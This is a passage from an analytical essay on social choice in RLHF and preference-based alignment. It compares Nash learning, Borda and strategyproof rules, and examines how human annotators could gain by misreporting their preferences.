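Average utility is meaningful only if users' utilities are comparable. Limiting them to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable by itself, since one user's utilities may span the whole range and another's only a hundredth of it. The shared β connects these spans to people's choices.

Dividing all the points by 100 fits the drug-warning example into this range. The majority gets 0.01 from the brief policy and 0 from the detailed one, while the minority gets 0 from the brief policy and 1 from the detailed one. Average utility is 0.0051 for the brief policy and 0.49 for the detailed policy, about 96 times as much. With β at 4.6, the brief policy wins 27% of comparisons, so Nash learning correctly picks the detailed policy. But if the majority users chose 100 times as consistently, they would pick the brief policy 99% of the time. It would win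 51% of all comparisons, so Nash learning would pick it and lose a factor of 96 in average utility, far above the supposed limit of 2.34.

When ballots are people's true rankings, the loss is the same however consistently people choose. The bound for Nash learning depends on information that a scale-invariant rule discards by design, so it doesn't apply to voting on true rankings. Gölz and colleagues cite older results for choices without noise, in which the Borda count and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion, and plurality does best among rules that don't randomise. They consider some of these recommendations unnatural, since few voting theorists would recommend plurality.

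The ratio also depends on where zero lies. Halving everyone's utilities and adding 0.5 keeps them between 0 and 1 and changes nobody's preferences, but lowers the ratio in the example from 96 to about 1.5. Distortion is therefore a good reason to prefer Nash learning to a pooled reward only for someone who already accepts that users' utilities are comparable, with a shared scale, a shared zero and a shared β.

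A guarantee for the population's average also allows large losses for particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that achieves the same bound for every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. The method needs only one comparison per user, but it gives different groups different lotteries over responses. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the KL constraint allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test measured welfare by averaging ratings, which again assumes that a given rating means the same to everyone.

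Giving each group the policy it prefers would also resolve the drug-warning case, but a developer who has to deploy a single policy can't do this.

### Equal say as a political ideal

Defenders of scale-invariant rules can also challenge premise 1 by pointing to elections, where votes count equally even though some voters have more at stake. Equal votes are based on the idea that citizens have the same standing to decide, so evidence of unequal stakes doesn't refute them. They also keep officials from deciding whose interests count for more. A developer who weighted users by their stakes would have that power, and a commercial interest in how to use it.

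In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models. They train several reward models so that, for every pair of responses, the share of models that score one response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. Only the order of each model's rewards matters. In the drug-warning case, models with 51% of the total weight would rank the brief policy higher. If the system picked one model at random for each request, in proportion to its weight, it would give brief answers 51% of the time, as the Nash rule does.

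The same paper shows how counting people can leave out a small minority. It proves that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with most people while keeping the shares nearly right. The removal test measures how often a model disagrees with people, but not how much is at stake. If 2% of users disagree with everyone else about a pair of responses, removing the model that represents them changes the predicted share by only two percentage points, whether those users would lose 1 point or 100.

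Political practice also supports equal say less than the comparison with elections suggests. Residents of one town don't vote on another town's bus routes, which is a crude way of matching voting power to stakes. Elections also take place alongside courts, constitutional rights and public debate, where people with a lot to lose can try to persuade others. A simulated vote among reward models gives the 49 users no chance to explain their medical needs. In the Habermas Machine experiments, minorities gained more influence than their share of the group only after they had written critiques.

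Giving everyone equal say is easier to justify when the people with the most at stake change from one decision to the next than when the same people repeatedly face serious harm so that others can benefit slightly.

### Trades, floors and rights

The whole-policy Nash rule can protect users who have high stakes on different issues, because it lets them trade what matters little to them for what matters a lot. But in the drug-warning case only one issue is in dispute, so the minority has nothing to offer in return. Trading also can't make up for some people having much more at stake overall than everyone else.

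A floor at the reference policy would protect the 49 users if that policy were the detailed one. If it were the brief one, the floor would block the warnings, because it treats the majority's trivial loss the same as the minority's dangerous one.

Rights can be more selective. A developer could require that answers about medicines always include serious warnings, and apply a scale-invariant rule only to policies that meet this requirement. The brief policy would fail, however many users preferred it. The developer would still have to judge stakes when deciding which harms are serious enough to justify a right. But this is a rough judgement about kinds of harm, which outsiders can examine and challenge, and it doesn't require a numerical weight for every user.

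*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* treats maximising average utility and limiting harm as optimisation problems over the same set of possible outcomes, so a developer could in principle calculate how much a particular limit would lower average utility. But a limit set in fitted reward points would protect consistent users more than erratic ones with the same amount to lose. A limit defined by the answer's content, such as requiring a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs, avoids this problem.

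## What users can gain by misreporting

If a rule gives more weight to users with more at stake, users have a reason to exaggerate. Scale-invariant rules seem to remove that reason, since multiplying all of one's rewards by the same number doesn't change the outcome. Under the plain sum, user 2 in the four-policy example could change the chosen policy from A to C by multiplying their rewards by twenty. The same exaggeration has no effect under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, range and ordinal rules.

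Other lies still work, as the table shows. The Nash rows measure gains from R, and the last column gives the liar's true reward.

| Lie | Rule | Honest result | Result after the lie | Liar's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 2 multiplies all rewards by 20 | Plain sum | A | C | 1.5 → 3 |
| User 2 multiplies all rewards by 20 | Nash, with lotteries | 6/7 B, 1/7 C | No change | 2.14 |
| User 1 claims a fallback of 7, not 4 | Nash, with lotteries | 6/7 B, 1/7 C | B | 12 → 14 |
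| User 1 reports C as −6, not 0 | Nash, with lotteries | 6/7 B, 1/7 C | B | 12 → 14 |
| User 1 reports B as 7, not 14 | Nash, single policy | B | A | 14 → 20 |
| User 1 registers twice | Nash, with lotteries | 6/7 B, 1/7 C | 5/6 B, 1/6 A | 12 → 15 |
| User 2 ranks B last | Borda count | B and C tie | C | 2.5 → 3 |

### Lies that keep the ranking

Users can gain by claiming a better fallback because the Nash rule gives more to people who would do well without an agreement, as the section on baselines explains. If the developer measures the baseline from R, user 1 can't name a figure, but can still exaggerate the fallback by favouring R's responses when comparing them with others. The lie is risky if everyone tries it. Suppose user 1 claims a fallback of 16 while users 2 and 3 each claim 2. No lottery satisfies all three claims, and if the developer keeps R as a result, the users get 4, 1 and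 1.

Understating a compromise works when the developer has to pick a single policy. Reporting B as 7 cuts user 1's reported gain from it to 3, so the product of gains is 3 for B and 4 for A. User 1's reported ranking is still A, B, R, C. If the developer can use lotteries, the same lie hurts user 1. The rule treats B as a poor compromise and mixes A and C instead, with probabilities of 26/45 and 19/45. User 1 gets 11.6, less than the 12 they would have got by reporting honestly.

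### Why cautious bargainers get less

Lying about B also makes User 1 appear much more willing to gamble. The false report implies that they consider B only as good as a gamble with a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of C, when their true preferences put those chances at 70% and 30%.

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a more risk-averse bargainer does worse. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates the result for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Person A is more risk-averse than person B if A dislikes every gamble B dislikes and some that B would accept. Making a person more risk-averse means replacing their gain u from a share x with φ(u), where φ is an increasing function that flattens out.

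Replacing u with φ(u) reduces the person's share under the Nash rule, which weighs a slightly larger share by the percentage it adds to their gain. With φ(0) = 0, this rate of increase is u′/u before the replacement and φ′(u)u′/φ(u) after it. The second rate is smaller because φ flattens out, which makes φ′(u) · u less than φ(u).

In the pie example, the agent with the square-root utility got a third. It would get half by reporting a straight line, as if each slice were worth the same. When two people divide a single good and can report only straight or flattening curves, a straight line is each person's best report whatever the other does, so they split the good equally. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studies two people who divide several goods and both distort their utilities. Under either rule, the equilibria include the divisions that honest trade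 from equal budgets would produce, so the result can still be fair when both people lie.

A user can also gain by appearing more risk-averse. Roth and Rothblum (1982) explain in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that a more risk-averse person needs better terms to accept a lottery that might leave them worse off than having no agreement. The winning lottery in the four-policy example carries this risk for user 1, who likes C less than R and has a 1/7 chance of getting C. Reporting C as −6 makes user 1 appear more averse to that risk, and the rule removes C from the lottery.

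Rausser and Simon show that the 1981 result is fragile even without such lotteries. Under the Nash rule, attitudes to bad outcomes are the ones that matter, so a bargainer can be more averse than another to every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or something nearly as bad, and still do better against every opponent.

There is also a dispute about whether the curve describes attitudes to risk. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, find it odd that risk aversion should affect a division that involves no chance. They use a theory of choice that separates the value of money from the attitude to risk. Under this theory, if both bargainers are risk-averse, greater risk aversion has no effect on the Nash division.

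For a fitted reward, the curve depends on the assumed noise model, not on any answers about gambles. Suppose a user picks B over C in 99.9% of comparisons and A over B in 90%. The Bradley–Terry model places B 76% of the way from C to A. With normally distributed noise, the same choices would place B 71% of the way. A user can therefore lose out under the Nash rule because of the developer's choice of noise model, even if they are neither cautious nor dishonest. A user who wants to change their own curve only needs to change how consistently they answer certain comparisons.

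### Burying a rival and counting twice

Ordinal rules ignore the shape of the curve, but users can still gain by submitting a false ranking. In the Borda count, B and C tie with 6 points each. User 2 prefers C, and can submit the ballot C, R, A, B instead of C, B, A, R. B then drops to 4 points, and C wins with 6 points to A's 5. Voting theorists call this tactic burying. It can also hurt the users who try it. If users 2 and 3 both submit C, A, R, B, then A, their third choice, wins with 7 points.

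Burying matters outside explicit elections, because a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by their Borda scores. A user who can add policies to the menu can also break the tie in C's favour by adding a slightly worse copy of C.

A user can register twice without misstating any preferences. Under the Nash rule, a second account squares user 1's gain in the product. Scale invariance does not prevent this, so the developer has to verify users' identities.

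### Why no good rule makes honesty safe

A rule is strategyproof if no user can gain by misreporting. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that pick one option, accept every combination of rankings, and have at least three possible winners.

The theorem concerns rankings, but switching to rewards doesn't avoid it. Suppose a user could report either of two sets of rewards that rank the policies in the same order but lead a rule to pick different winners. If the user's true rewards lead to the lower-ranked winner, the user would gain by reporting the other set. A strategyproof rule that picks one policy can therefore use only each user's ranking, so the theorem applies. With three or more policies, users can gain by misreporting in some situations under single-policy versions of the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky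 and range rules, as well as under plurality and the Schulze method. The theorem doesn't establish how common those situations are.

With only two policies, a majority vote is strategyproof. With more, lotteries help only a little. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof lottery over rules can use only rules that depend on a single user's ballot and rules that always choose between the same two policies. One such lottery adopts a random user's favourite, so it never picks a compromise that nobody ranks first.

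Restricting preferences to single-peaked ones helps more, because the developer can then choose the median favourite. In the four-policy example, with the policies in the order R, A, B, C, the favourites are A, C and C, so the median is C. If User 1 claimed to like R best, the median would still be C.

### The cost of safe honesty in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to training with several users. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. The developer gives each user a fixed set of pairs to compare, and a user can answer as though they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward.

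In one of their examples, user 1 cares only about the first of two features and user 2 only about the second. Response a has features (½, ½) and response b has (¾, 0). If both users answer honestly, the total rewards are 1 for a and ¾ for b, so a wins and user 1 gets ½. If user 1 answers as though they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first, their reported reward for a falls to 0. The totals become ½ and ¾, so b wins and user 1 gets ¾. The same lie can also succeed under a rule that maximises the lowest reward.

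A more extreme example targets Zhong and colleagues' method for maximising the sum of rewards. One user who cares very slightly about getting b reports the largest reward for it that the model allows. This outweighs all the other users' small rewards combined, so total welfare falls almost to zero. Zhong and colleagues now state that their guarantees assume non-strategic feedback.

These examples are weaker evidence against scale-invariant rules. Each has only two responses, so a lie that preserves their order changes only the scale and shift of the rewards, which such a rule ignores. But the paper's main theorem covers every rule, including scale-invariant ones, and shows that with k users, a strategyproof rule can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare.

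The proof uses a situation much like the four-policy example. Each user has a different favourite worth 1, they all share a second choice worth almost 1, and everything else is worth almost nothing to them. The shared second choice gives total welfare of nearly k, while the favourite of a dictator or a randomly chosen user gives about 1. Rules limited to two fixed options do no better, because the shared second choice may not be one of them. With 100 users, a rule that gives no one a reason to misreport can therefore lose 99% of the possible welfare. As long as rewards aren't negative, picking a random user's favourite always achieves at least 1/k of the possible welfare, because each user has a 1/k chance of getting their best outcome.

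Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better guarantee by also assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the policy independently. Their method estimates each user's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across plausible values of those medians. If the weights are known exactly, nobody gains by lying. If the developer has to estimate d weights from n comparisons per user, the possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover all the policies that a lie could lead to.

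With known weights and an odd number of users, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. Only the sign of the median matters, so multiplying one user's weights by ten has no effect. The policy approaches the highest average reward as the number of users grows, but only if the median weight is close to the average. In the drug-warning case, 51 users give brevity a weight of 1 and 49 give it −100. The median is 1 and the average is about −48.5, so the method would leave out the warnings. The assumption about features is also hard for a language model to meet, because it can't make an answer both more detailed and shorter at will.

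### Giving each user a budget of votes

Another approach is to expect tactical behaviour and limit its effect. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, do this for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories play the role of users. Their method, Nash voting, takes its name from Nash's equilibrium, not his bargaining rule:

1. Every theory starts with the same budget of votes.
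2. At each step, it casts votes of any size for or against each available action.
3. The agent multiplies the votes by its credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total.
4. The size of a theory's votes is deducted from its budget.

A separate neural network learns to vote on behalf of each theory and is trained to maximize that theory's rewards. Multiplying a theory's rewards by ten doesn't give it more votes.

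Ecoffet and Lehman tested the method on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes and harms someone else. With a single decision, both theories cast all their votes, so the theory with the higher credence wins however many people are on the track. With two such decisions in a row, the theories save votes for the more important one, so the stakes begin to affect the outcome.

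Nash voting also tends to miss compromises. In one test, the agent could push a man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism ranked pushing him highest and the rival theory ranked doing nothing highest, so diverting the trolley was a reasonable compromise. Apart from minor glitches, the agent never chose the compromise, because the stronger theory's votes could always secure its top option. The agent did choose it occasionally when the networks had trained without knowing which opponent they faced. Training was often unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman also raise the untested possibility that a theory could create emergencies to make its rivals use up their votes.

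They also tried computing the votes directly from each theory's rewards, scaled to equal variance. This restored the compromise, but adding a disastrous option that neither theory would choose changed the result. The designer knows the theories' rewards because the designer writes them, whereas a developer has to learn users' rewards from answers that may be false.

Budgets create the same double-counting problem. In a variant with quadratic costs, a theory's voting power is the square root of its budget, so theories with budgets of 0.4 and 0.6 have 0.63 and 0.77 votes. Splitting the first into two near-identical theories with budgets of 0.2 each raises its total to 0.89, which is enough to win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving all theories equal budgets and multiplying their votes by credence afterwards.

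### What users can do with comparisons

Real users choose between responses instead of submitting reward functions, which makes precise lies harder but still possible. Suppose user 1's rewards are divided by ten and each policy is treated as a single response. To lower B from 14 to 7 on the original scale, user 1 would pick B over R 57% of the time instead of 73%, A over B 79% instead of 65%, and B over C 67% instead of 80%. User 1 would still usually pick the response they truly prefer in every pair, so the answers would look like ordinary inconsistency.

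Knowing which way to lie is harder. The lie about B raises user 1's reward if the developer picks a single policy but lowers it if lotteries are allowed, and burying B can cause A to be chosen. A user therefore needs a fair idea of the rule and of what others want. One person in a large population also has little influence. With 1,000 users like user 1 and 2,000 like the other two, one user who falsely reported a fallback of 7 would gain about 0.003 points of reward, compared with 2 points in the three-user example.

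Misreporting is a greater danger when a few organisations each count as one party, or when many people coordinate. Vojnović also describes a network of agents that observe one another, where one widely observed agent with a manipulated reward model can decide the result, however large the network is.

Kleine Buening and colleagues, like Vojnović, analyse what annotators could achieve by misreporting, but don't measure how often they try it. Experiments on ordinary bargaining suggest that developers shouldn't count on honesty even when it is a user's best strategy. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* reports that people kept asking for better terms than their true valuations justified, even when an honest bid was the best choice whatever the other side did.

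A strict floor at the reference policy R gives a single liar the most power. If the developer has to pick one policy, user 1 can answer as though B were worse than R. The floor then allows only one new policy, A. This would work even if a thousand other users preferred B, as long as they all liked A better than R.
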